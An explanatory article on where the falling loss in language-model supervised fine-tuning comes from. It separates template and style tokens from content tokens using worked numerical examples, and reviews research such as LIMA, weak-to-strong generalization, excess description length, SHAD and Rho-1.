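# Format and style tokens in the falling loss of language model fine-tuning

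## What fine-tuning minimizes and why the speed of fitting matters

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on prompts paired with example answers. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example answers, and the loss often drops steeply at the start. Much of that early drop can come from wording that many answers share, such as a stock opening, list markers or a standard closing line, rather than from the parts that answer the particular question. The source of the drop matters because researchers sometimes use how fast a model fits an example to judge whether it already knew the content.

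### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. After the question and the label "A:", we would expect the model to give "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin" after "Charles". To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

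A model acquires this ability in pretraining, a long first stage of next-token prediction over a vast body of text. It also learns facts there, because facts help with prediction. Some arithmetic helps it predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", and some knowledge of literary history helps it predict the name after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is".

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned. It may have the facts and still be of little use. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reprint an early example in which someone asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, since one such request might well follow another on a page, but it doesn't answer the question.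 Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this problem by training the model on examples that pair an instruction with a correct response. The model still predicts next tokens under the same loss.

The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

token loss = −ln p

A token that the model gave a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. These losses are in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains a token's loss as the length of a code. If someone used the model's predictions to encode the text for transmission, less probable tokens would need longer codes. Cross-entropy loss is the average loss per token over the data.

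For a whole answer the token losses add up. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write the fine-tuning loss for a prompt I and an answer of n tokens, C₁ to Cₙ, in this form:

L = −[ln P(C₁ | I) + ln P(C₂ | I, C₁) + … + ln P(Cₙ | I, C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)]

The sum begins at the first token of the answer. The prompt's tokens serve as context for every prediction but add nothing to the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for excluding them. The model should learn to write the response, not the user's question, and a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorize prompts.

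Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention, and it does not always give the best model. Shi and colleagues also trained models with the prompt included in the loss and got better results in many of their tests, especially when the prompts were long and the answers short, or when there were few training examples. They attributed the gain to less overfitting. Their loss still excluded the fixed markers that separate user from assistant, because these never change, but it included stock phrases inside the answers.

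### One answer, token by token

Suppose a training example asks who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and the answer given is "The answer is Charles Darwin." Other answers in the dataset follow the same pattern. "The", "answer", "is", the full stop and the marker that ends the answer are surface tokens, which are set by format, template or style and could appear unchanged under many different prompts. "Charles" and "Darwin" are content tokens, which depend on this prompt. The probabilities below are invented, but a base model that has learned the fact but has never been trained on the format might produce similar ones.

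| Token | Kind | Probability | Token loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | surface | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| answer | surface | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | surface | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Charles | content | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Darwin | content | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| . | surface | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| end-of-answer marker | surface | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The total is about 13.1 nats, of which the author's name accounts for less than 0.4. The formula gives both kinds of token the same weight and uses only their probabilities.

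The training signal is also much stronger for "answer" than for "Darwin". A model computes a raw score for each candidate token before it produces probabilities, and the derivative of the token loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1. This is −0.98 for "answer" and −0.02 for "Darwin". The first training step therefore pushes the score of "answer" up about fifty times as hard, only because the model predicted "answer" badly.

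A developer could choose other weights. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning as the special case where prompt tokens have weight zero and response tokens have weight one. It warns that full weight on the response can make a model overfit common response patterns. It proposes one adjustable weight for prompt tokens and another for response tokens, so "answer" and "Darwin" would still count equally within the response.

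### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If so much of fine-tuning goes into fitting wording, wording may be nearly all that it teaches. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. "Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment, a prediction they could test.

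The researchers built a training set of exactly 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for story premises and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a uniform style, so they discarded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and, where a wikiHow article opened with "This article", changed the phrase to "The following answer". Many of the answers they wrote acknowledge the question before answering it, and every answer in the set ends with a new end-of-turn marker that had no meaning from pretraining. The answers therefore share many surface tokens by design.

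The model was LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems from spring 2023. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent turns in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

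This is good evidence for the claim about format, since a few examples were clearly enough to set the style. The evidence on knowledge is less direct. A thousand examples can hardly have contained the facts needed for 300 varied test prompts, so most of those facts must have come from pretraining. But this doesn't show whether fine-tuning on other data could add knowledge, and a preference study does not measure which facts a model gained. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, therefore called the support from LIMA indirect and looked for a more direct test.

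Loss was a poor guide to quality in the same project. As training went on, Zhou and colleagues saw perplexity (the exponential of the average token loss) rise on held-out Stack Exchange answers, which would normally suggest overfitting. But the quality of the model's own answers, as graded by ChatGPT, also rose. They chose by hand which version to keep.

The hypothesis is still current. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant perspective. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that it has lacked a precise definition and offers one based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes that program drastically shorter for many tasks.

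People often confuse the hypothesis with two narrower claims. One is that fine-tuning changes the rank of few tokens, so the base model and the fine-tuned model mostly favour the same next token. The other is that surface tokens account for most of the fall in loss. Neither implies that fine-tuning adds no knowledge. A fine-tuned model could favour the same token as the base model at nine positions in ten and still have learned a new fact at the tenth. Stock phrases could account for most of the fall in loss during a training run that also teaches the model a hundred names.

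### Elicitation and new learning

Elicitation is training that draws out an ability the model already has rather than teaching a new one. The clearest example is training on answers that are worse than those the model could give.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up such a case at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels, and took its score as a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling that the student closes:

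performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the value is 0.5. If the student only copied the weak model, the value would be 0.

The students did better than that. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and close to 80% once Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that favoured confident predictions. They argue that the weak supervisor doesn't need to teach the task, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Averaging out the teacher's random slips probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a weak model's errors cluster on particular examples, and Burns and colleagues regard such errors as much harder to overcome than uniform noise. Results were particularly poor when the task was to predict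 which chatbot answers people prefer. They also concede that elicitation may have been artificially easy, since the pretraining text already contained human-level performance on such tasks.

These language tasks were yes-or-no classifications, so the labels contained almost no wording to imitate. Training on the flawed labels therefore elicited more than a style, and elicitation should not be equated with learning a format. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a later theoretical paper, also assumes that the strong model has relevant knowledge from pretraining, and studies how training on the weak model makes that knowledge salient.

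Outside such a set-up, the two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves "elicitation" for training that only makes behaviours already within the base model's reach more reliable, and notes that a better score after fine-tuning does not show which kind of learning took place. Donoway and colleagues add that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, since the model fails the test either way. The difference matters for safety, they explain, because people with little data and computing power may be able to draw out a latent ability, while installing an absent one takes more of both.

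### Why fast fitting looks like prior knowledge

The speed of fitting seems to offer a way to tell whether fine-tuning draws out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. A model that already has the ability only needs to learn that the task calls for it. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "A simple addition problem" are both defensible replies. For a model that can already add, one training example may be enough to settle which reply is wanted. A model without the ability has to learn it from the data, and it has to learn separate facts one by one.

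Other results fit this reasoning. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, which would be surprising if the training had to store a new skill. In experiments on factual questions, models were slower to fit answers they could not already produce than answers they could.

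Donoway and colleagues turn the intuition into a quantity, excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the loss falls quickly to its final level, the excess is small. A small excess with a large gain in ability suggests that fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had, while a large excess suggests that it taught the model something new.

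But a model can also fit an example fast because the wording is predictable. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that, in their framework, a model learns a format such as "The answer is X" quickly, and that the format's early effect on the loss can hide what is happening to the ability.

Using the invented figures above, suppose that training on a few hundred other questions with answers in the same pattern raises the surface tokens in the Darwin answer to probabilities between 0.95 and 0.99 but leaves the probabilities of "Charles" and "Darwin" unchanged. The loss on that answer drops from 13.1 nats to about 0.5, even though the model has learned nothing about Darwin.

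If the question is instead about an obscure novel, the base model might give the author's first name a probability of 0.001 and the surname 0.01. The loss on the answer then starts at 24.2 nats and falls to 11.7. This example would count as fitted if the criterion were a halving of its loss, but the model's chance of producing the author's name is still one in 100,000.

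## Working out which tokens account for a fall in loss

The losses on individual tokens can show whether a model has learned an author's name or only the sentence around it, which the average loss on an answer cannot show. Anyone who can run the model before and after fine-tuning can save these losses, sort the tokens into groups and calculate how much each group contributed to the fall.

### The calculation

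The first step is to record the loss on every answer token in a fixed set of prompts and answers, once with the base model and once with the fine-tuned model. For each token, the model gets the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens as context. Both models score the existing answers instead of generating their own, so the two lists of losses line up token by token.

Both runs must have the same prompt layout and the same tokens counted towards the loss, or part of the difference in loss will come from the measurement. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) follow this rule in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which compares about a thousand fine-tuning runs. They keep a run only if its validation loss, the loss on examples held out of training, ends below the base model's loss on the same tokens.

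Loss on the training answers may fall partly because the model has memorized names in them, while a fall in loss on held-out answers comes from something that carried over to new prompts.

The next step is to assign every token to a group, preferably by a rule set before anyone looks at the losses. *Rho-1* (2024), a paper on pretraining, instead sorts tokens by how their loss changed. It fits a straight line to each token's loss during training. Tokens whose fitted loss drops by more than 0.2 form a high-to-low group, and those whose fitted loss rises by more than 0.2 form a low-to-high group. The rest count as staying high or staying low, depending on whether they end above or below the average. This is a good way to find out which tokens improved, but the high-to-low group accounts for the fall by definition, so its share doesn't measure how much of the fall came from format or content.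 Measuring that requires a rule that sorts tokens into surface and content without using the fall.

The share of each group is then

share of the fall = (number of tokens in the group × average fall per token) ÷ total fall

The total fall is the loss before training minus the loss after, summed over all tokens, so the groups' shares of it add up to 100%. If one group's loss rises, its share is negative and the other shares add up to more than 100%. When the total fall is close to zero, the percentages become huge and unstable, which is a good reason to report each group's change in nats as well.

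### A 40-token answer

Suppose an answer has 40 tokens. Four are content tokens, 12 belong to a template that every answer in the dataset shares, and 24 are ordinary connecting tokens such as "of" and "which". The figures are invented.

| Group | Tokens | Loss before | Loss after | Fall per token | Fall of the group | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4 | 3.0 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4% |
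| Template | 12 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 22.8 | 87% |
| Connecting | 24 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 9% |
| Whole answer | 40 | 1.2 | 0.545 | 0.655 | 26.2 | 100% |

The mean loss falls by more than half, and template tokens account for 87% of the fall. The loss on the four content tokens hardly changes. The probability that the model gets all four right, given the rest of the answer, rises from about one in 163,000 to one in 60,000.

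The model may have learned facts even when the template accounts for a large share of the fall in loss. If training had also brought the loss on each of the four content tokens down to 0.1 nats, the model would give each of them a probability of about 0.9, but the template would still account for 62% of the fall and the content tokens for 32%. The share measures only how much each group of tokens contributes to the fall in average loss, so finding out whether the model learned the content requires looking at the content tokens' own losses.

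The average loss can barely change even when a model gets much better at predicting content. If one token in 200 is the name that answers the question, and training cuts that token's loss by 2 nats, this lowers the mean by only 0.01 nats. O'Neill and colleagues use the same margin to group learning rates as near the optimum.

The share is also a poor measure of how often the model's most likely token changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.55 to 0.95 adds about 0.55 nats to the fall, even though it was already the base model's most likely token.

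### Four shares that people confuse

When someone writes that certain tokens "dominate" the loss, they may mean any of four quantities. In the constructed example these differ widely:

| Group | Share of tokens | Share of remaining loss | Share of the fall | Share of the gradient at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 10% | 50% | 4% | 16% |
| Template | 30% | 6% | 87% | 44% |
| Connecting | 60% | 44% | 9% | 40% |

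Remaining loss is the easiest of these measures to misread, because it can be calculated from the fine-tuned model alone. That model has learned the template tokens, so they account for very little of the remaining loss. Half of the loss is on content tokens, which could lead someone who looked only at this model to assume that training had mostly been about content.

The gradient column uses the same derivative as the Darwin example, so the push on the correct token's score has size 1 − p. If every token has its group's average loss, the push is 0.95 for a content token, 0.86 for a template token and 0.39 for a connecting token. Multiplying each push by the number of tokens in its group gives 3.8, 10.4 and 9.4, and the table shows each group's share of the total.

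*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) criticizes ordinary fine-tuning for weighting all tokens equally, since only a few tokens in a chain of reasoning decide whether the result is correct. Equal weighting means only that no token's loss gets an extra multiplier, and some tokens still change the model more than others.

In this example, connecting tokens account for 40% of the gradient on the output scores but only 9% of the fall in loss. This can happen because gradients from different answers cancel. Where "and" and "but" would both be natural, one training answer raises the score of "and" and the next raises the score of "but". At a fixed position in a template, every answer raises the score of the same token. The gradient shares may differ for the model's internal parameters, which are what training changes. They also apply only to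 the first training step. By the end of training, the template's share has fallen from 44% to 9%.

### Why frequent tokens weigh heavily

An average over tokens counts each occurrence once, so a word that occurs a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of a word that occurs once. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, write the average loss in a form that makes this explicit:

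average loss = sum over all words of (the word's share of the text × the word's own average loss)

Chung and Kim trained small models from scratch on web text, varying only the vocabulary size, from about 24,000 tokens to 196,000. The 2,500 most frequent words make up about 75% of the text and accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss. As the vocabulary grew, the average loss fell by roughly 0.1 nats on these words but rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136, so that figure alone would not reveal that the models had become much worse at rare words.

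In Chung and Kim's data, the frequent words' share of the text matches their share of the loss, but the two shares can differ. In the constructed example, the connecting tokens make up 60% of the answer but only a quarter of its starting loss.

These were pretraining runs, but the formula applies to any average over tokens, and a template's words recur often in a fine-tuning set. If 1,000 answers share the twelve template tokens above, a fall of 1.9 nats at one template position counts 1,000 times in the total, while a fall on a particular author's name may count only once. This would be true even if the model learned names and templates equally fast.

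The mix of tokens also makes average losses hard to compare between datasets. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on four customer datasets that differ about twentyfold in the number of answer tokens per example. The base model's loss explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in final loss, while the number of answer tokens explained about 60%. The researchers therefore compared improvements over the base model instead of absolute losses. This removes differences in starting loss but not in token mix, and the choice of dataset still explained 69 to 88% of the variation in improvement. With only four datasets, the study cannot separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of other differences between the datasets.

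### Abrupt learning under a smooth average

Suppose 100 tokens each start with a loss of 2 nats, and at every training step the loss on one of them drops to zero. The average loss falls by 0.02 nats per step, although no single token improves gradually.

Something similar happens in pretraining, according to Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded the losses of individual held-out tokens at many points along the way. A typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training and then stayed on a lower plateau. They describe this with an S-shaped curve:

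loss at step t ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

The function σ rises from 0 to 1. The midpoint of the drop is at step τ, called the token's learning time, and λ sets how sudden the drop is. When training was repeated with other random seeds, the same token's loss dropped at about the same time.

The average of the fitted curves closely matched the smooth overall loss. The tokens' drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in timing, so the overall curve depends mostly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage. Wang and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems of controlled difficulty, with equal numbers at each of ten levels. The model learned the easy levels first and the hard ones last, while the overall loss fell smoothly and almost in a straight line.

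Models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words earlier than those that depended on distant context. If fine-tuning works the same way, the loss would fall early on template tokens and later on tokens that state individual facts.

This last step is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues studied pretraining on very large corpora. The individual losses were also noisy, and they use the S-shaped curve as a simple way to locate each token's main drop, without claiming that learning follows it exactly. But an average can hide differences between tokens in fine-tuning too, even when it covers only one group of tokens. In the 40-token answer, the loss on the four content tokens falls by 0.25 nats on average. All four may have improved slightly, or the loss on one may have fallen from 3.0 to 2.0, raising its probability from 5% to 14%,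 while the other three stayed the same. We need each token's loss to tell which happened, and losses saved at several points during training to tell when.

### Fixed templates and free choices of style

Style covers more than templates, and some stylistic words remain hard to predict even after long training. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found a clear case of this in long reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before a final answer. They collected two sets of solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems, one written by DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the other by gpt-oss-120b. A program checked that every final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned four base models on each set.

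After training, the token losses had a long tail. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models, about 55% of the tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions had a loss below 0.1 nats before fine-tuning, and about 75% did afterwards. The average training loss on these solutions settled at 0.2 to 0.3 nats. The tokens below 0.1 nats can contribute at most about 0.075 nats to that average, so most of the remaining loss comes from the other quarter of the tokens.

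Li and colleagues found that the most common words among the worst-predicted tenth of the tokens were mostly ones that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now" in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and "Thus", "Check" and "Wait" in the gpt-oss solutions. The average loss on a selection of these words fell from 3.54 to 1.53 nats in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and from 4.08 to 1.78 nats in the gpt-oss solutions.

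The model clearly learned something about these words, since their loss fell by 2.0 and 2.3 nats per token, more than that of the template tokens in the constructed example. They still remained among the hardest tokens to predict, partly because Li and colleagues picked them from the high-loss tail. The averages aren't enough to calculate the words' share of the total fall, which also depends on how often they occur. Li and colleagues describe the tail as the main source of the training signal, but that claim is about the gradient, not the fall in loss.

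A word like "Perhaps" counts as a surface token because it could open a step in the solution to almost any problem, but its loss may not fall as low as a template's. If every answer begins with "The answer is", a model can learn to predict those words with a loss near zero. A reasoning step, however, has several reasonable openings. If a writer uses five of them equally often and the context gives no hint which comes next, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A model may go from 3.5 nats to about 1.6 by learning which five openings the writer uses. It could then lower its loss further on the training answers by memorizing them, but not on new answers.

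A decomposition of the loss should therefore group fixed templates separately from free choices of style. If they were combined, the style words that stay hard to predict would make the template look only partly learned, and the large early fall in loss on the template would make the style choices look more predictable than they are.

The average loss also depends on the proportion of such words. Training loss on the gpt-oss solutions levelled off at around 0.6 nats, more than twice as high as on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, although the selected words had similar losses in both. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the DeepSeek-R1 solutions containing more routine tokens, such as the steps of a simple sum, which lower the average. As an invented example, suppose turning-point words have a mean loss of 1.6 nats and routine tokens have a mean loss of 0.05. A text with 10% turning-point words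 then has a mean loss of 0.21 nats, and a text with 30% has a mean loss of 0.52.

All four models scored higher on average across five mathematics tests after training on the gpt-oss solutions than after training on the solutions with lower loss. Llama3.1-8B averaged 50.5%, compared with 29.5%.

A surface token such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively" can mark a real decision about what to do next. When Li and colleagues kept only the half of the DeepSeek-R1 solutions with the fewest steps containing such words, the average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. The filter removed solutions that kept jumping to new ideas, so it changed the reasoning as well as the wording. This is another reason not to treat a fall in loss on surface tokens as proof that a model learned only style.

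### Measurements on real training data

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much of the fall in loss comes from surface tokens and how much from content tokens on ordinary instruction data. There is therefore no measured figure to compare with the 87% in the constructed example, and the general claim that surface tokens account for most of the early fall is based on reasoning and on evidence from related cases.

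*Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses the same before-and-after method with different groups of tokens. It records LLaMA-2-7B's loss on each token of an instruction and an accompanying example, fine-tunes the model on that example, and records the losses again. On average, the loss fell more for tokens in the example than for tokens in the instruction. Both groups contain surface and content tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the two. Calculating each group's share of the total fall would also require multiplying its average fall per token by its number of tokens.

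*Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) comes closest to a direct measurement. Zhang and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts and asked how much of the fall in loss came from topic, from style and from facts. They had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts to change only one of the three at a time, rather than sorting tokens. One version kept the topic and academic tone but replaced the facts with false ones. Another kept the facts but used casual language.

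Comparing losses on the original and rewritten abstracts separates the effects of topic, style and facts. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.30 nats per token on the real abstracts and by 0.27 on the versions with false facts. A model that had learned only the topic and style would improve equally on both, so knowledge of the facts accounts for the remaining 0.03. These figures are invented, but Zhang and Wu found the same pattern, with topic and style accounting for most of the fall and facts for a small part that kept growing as they added training data. The effects of topic and style were strongest in the first ten or so tokens of a text, while the effect of facts was spread fairly evenly.

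This is good evidence that a model can learn facts during a training run even when most of the fall in loss comes from other things, but it doesn't give a figure for instruction data. The abstracts had no prompts, so the models had to learn to expect biomedical text from the first word. In instruction data, the question usually reveals the topic before the answer begins, so the model has less to gain from learning to expect the topic. The method also assumes that style and facts are independent once the topic is given, and it depends on the rewriting, which human judges found successful in about 95% of cases.

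## Sorting tokens into surface and content

Measuring how much of a fall in loss comes from surface tokens requires first identifying those tokens. This is easy to do by hand for "The answer is Charles Darwin", but a fine-tuning dataset can hold tens of thousands of answers, so researchers use rules or models to sort the tokens. They developed most of these methods to improve training by finding the tokens that deserve the most weight, and a method can do that well but still identify surface tokens poorly.

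### Hand-written rules

The simplest method is a list of regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of characters. They suit data with a rigid layout. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies examples in which a model chooses a software function to handle a user's request. A typical answer has a "Thought" field with a few sentences of reasoning, an "Action" field with the function's name and an "Action Input" field with the values to pass to it. A handful of patterns can find the field names, brackets and colons.

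The stock phrases inside the reasoning are harder to catch. Many answers contain some version of "Based on the user's request", "By doing so" or "This way", but the wording varies, so no list of patterns quite covers it. Patterns can also match too much, as when one meant for the colons in a data format also matches the colon in "10:30". Every new format also needs new patterns.

Hand-written rules still have an advantage for measurement, because researchers can settle on them before looking at any losses and others can check them.

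### The shuffle test

Ye and colleagues designed the SHuffle-Aware Discriminator (SHAD) to find stock phrases without a list. It divides tokens into "boilerplate" and "reasoning", which correspond closely to surface and content tokens. A surface token would be just as likely if the answer belonged to a different prompt, and SHAD uses this to separate the two kinds.

The researchers start with a random 1% of the dataset, which would be about 280 of the roughly 28,000 tool-use examples in their experiments. Within this sample, they reassign the answers to the wrong prompts, so a request for the weather in New York might now have an answer about smartphones. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on these mismatched pairs with the ordinary loss. The copy can learn the field names and stock phrases, which are the same whatever the prompt, but not which function a request calls for, because the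 answers are now unrelated to the prompts.

Finally, the researchers return to the correctly matched data and calculate the loss on each answer token twice, once with the original model and once with the copy. For the token yₖ, the difference is

LD(yₖ) = l_s(yₖ) − l_o(yₖ)

Here l_s is the loss under the copy trained on shuffled data and l_o is the loss under the original model. Both models see the correct prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. SHAD labels the token reasoning if LD is positive and boilerplate otherwise.

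The Darwin example shows how this works. The base model's probabilities are the invented ones used earlier, and those after shuffled training are also invented.

| Token | Base model | After shuffled training | LD (nats) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.94 | boilerplate |
| answer | 0.02 | 0.97 | −3.88 | boilerplate |
| is | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.49 | boilerplate |
| Charles | 0.70 | 0.20 | +1.25 | reasoning |
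| Darwin | 0.98 | 0.985 | −0.005 | boilerplate |
| . | 0.50 | 0.97 | −0.66 | boilerplate |
| end-of-answer marker | 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.58 | boilerplate |

The probability of "Charles" drops because the copy has learned that the names in answers have nothing to do with the questions. But SHAD wrongly labels "Darwin" as boilerplate. The surname hardly depends on the prompt once "Charles" is in place, and its loss falls by only 0.005 nats, which SHAD treats the same as the fall of 4.58 nats on the end-of-answer marker. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their rigid threshold may need refinement. For measurement, a researcher could put tokens with an LD close to zero in a separate group.

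Ye and colleagues found hand-labelling too inconsistent to check the whole classification, so they checked only the format tokens that regular expressions can identify, such as brackets and field names. SHAD mislabelled 0.82% of these in ToolBench and 2.62% in APIGen, the two sets of tool-use examples, so it rarely misses obvious formatting. These rates don't measure how often it labels a content token boilerplate, since a program that labelled every token boilerplate would make no errors on this test.

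One of their examples shows that kind of error. In an answer about smartphones, the function name "smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2" appears in the Thought field, and SHAD labels "smart_phones" as reasoning and the rest as boilerplate. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model can learn "amazon_api_v2" from shuffled answers because it is common to many function names. When the name appears again in the Action field, SHAD labels all of it as boilerplate, because the model can copy it from the Thought field.

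### What better scores say about the labels

As a further check, Ye and colleagues used the labels in training. Their reasoning-highlighted fine-tuning calculates the loss separately for the boilerplate tokens (L_b) and the reasoning tokens (L_r), and gives more weight to whichever is higher:

loss = w_b × L_b + w_r × L_r

w_r = exp(L_r/τ) / [exp(L_b/τ) + exp(L_r/τ)], and w_b = 1 − w_r

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights depend on the difference between the two losses. With τ = 1, losses of 0.2 for boilerplate and 1.0 for reasoning give weights of 0.31 and 0.69. If the two losses converge, both weights approach 0.5. Reasoning tokens typically had the higher loss in this data, so they got the higher weight. Before any training on a new format, the boilerplate could have the higher loss, as it does in the Darwin answer, and would then get the higher weight.

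Ye and colleagues trained two models on the tool-use examples mixed with general conversations. They tested them on four tool-use benchmarks, two similar to the training data and two unlike it. They also tried fixed weights in place of the adaptive ones, and regular expressions in place of SHAD. These are the average scores:

| Training method | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.5 | 55.4 |
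| Regular expressions, fixed weights | 44.5 | 49.3 |
| Regular expressions, adaptive weights | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| SHAD, fixed weights | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| SHAD, adaptive weights | 59.3 | 60.0 |

With the same adaptive weights, SHAD's labels gave scores almost 10 points higher than labels from regular expressions, which did worse than plain fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the regular expressions find format tokens but leave stock phrases in the same group as the reasoning.

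But a higher score shows only that the labels helped training, not that each one was correct. SHAD's labels raised the scores even though they marked repeated function names as boilerplate. Ye and colleagues also didn't do a run with randomly assigned labels, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on choosing the right tokens.

The Nexus benchmark accounts for about half of the total gain for LLaMA3-8B, whose Nexus score rose from 14.0 to 27.8, and about two thirds for LLaMA3.1-8B, whose score rose from 19.5 to 32.0. The expected output on Nexus is only a function call. In the examples that Ye and colleagues reprint, the model with plain fine-tuning added a heading and an explanation in the style of its training data. In one case its function call was identical to the other model's, and only the surrounding wording differed. In another it used a placeholder instead of running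 the search the user had asked for, which is a reasoning error. The gain on Nexus therefore probably reflects both better function calls and less imitation of the training template. The reduced imitation supports the view that SHAD finds template wording, but provides little evidence about its reasoning labels.

### Excess loss

SHAD compares two models, one of which has learned from mismatched answers. *Rho-1*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), also compares two models, but the second one learns from ordinary high-quality text. This reference model gives a target for each token:

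excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

The current model then trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, typically the top 60% or 70%. This is meant to skip tokens that the model already predicts well and those that even the reference model can't predict. When a small model continued pretraining on mathematical web pages, the loss fell markedly on only 26% of tokens. It was already low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. Training on the selected tokens improved average scores on mathematics tests by about 16 points for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 10 points for one with 7 billion.

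High excess loss means that a token is learnable and the model hasn't learned it yet, which can be true of a fact or a template. Suppose the reference model has been fine-tuned on answers in the Darwin format and gives "answer" a probability of 0.97. The excess loss is then 3.88 nats on "answer" and close to zero on "Darwin". The method would select the template word and skip the name, whereas SHAD would classify the template word as boilerplate. Once the current model has learned the template, the excess loss on "answer" disappears.

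Ye and colleagues adapted this approach to their tool-use data by training only on tokens whose loss fell from high to low in a reference run. Both models scored lower on average than with plain fine-tuning. Scores rose on the two unfamiliar benchmarks but fell steeply on StableToolBench, from 43.1 to 24.5 for LLaMA3-8B. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result to the method's failure to distinguish boilerplate from reasoning.

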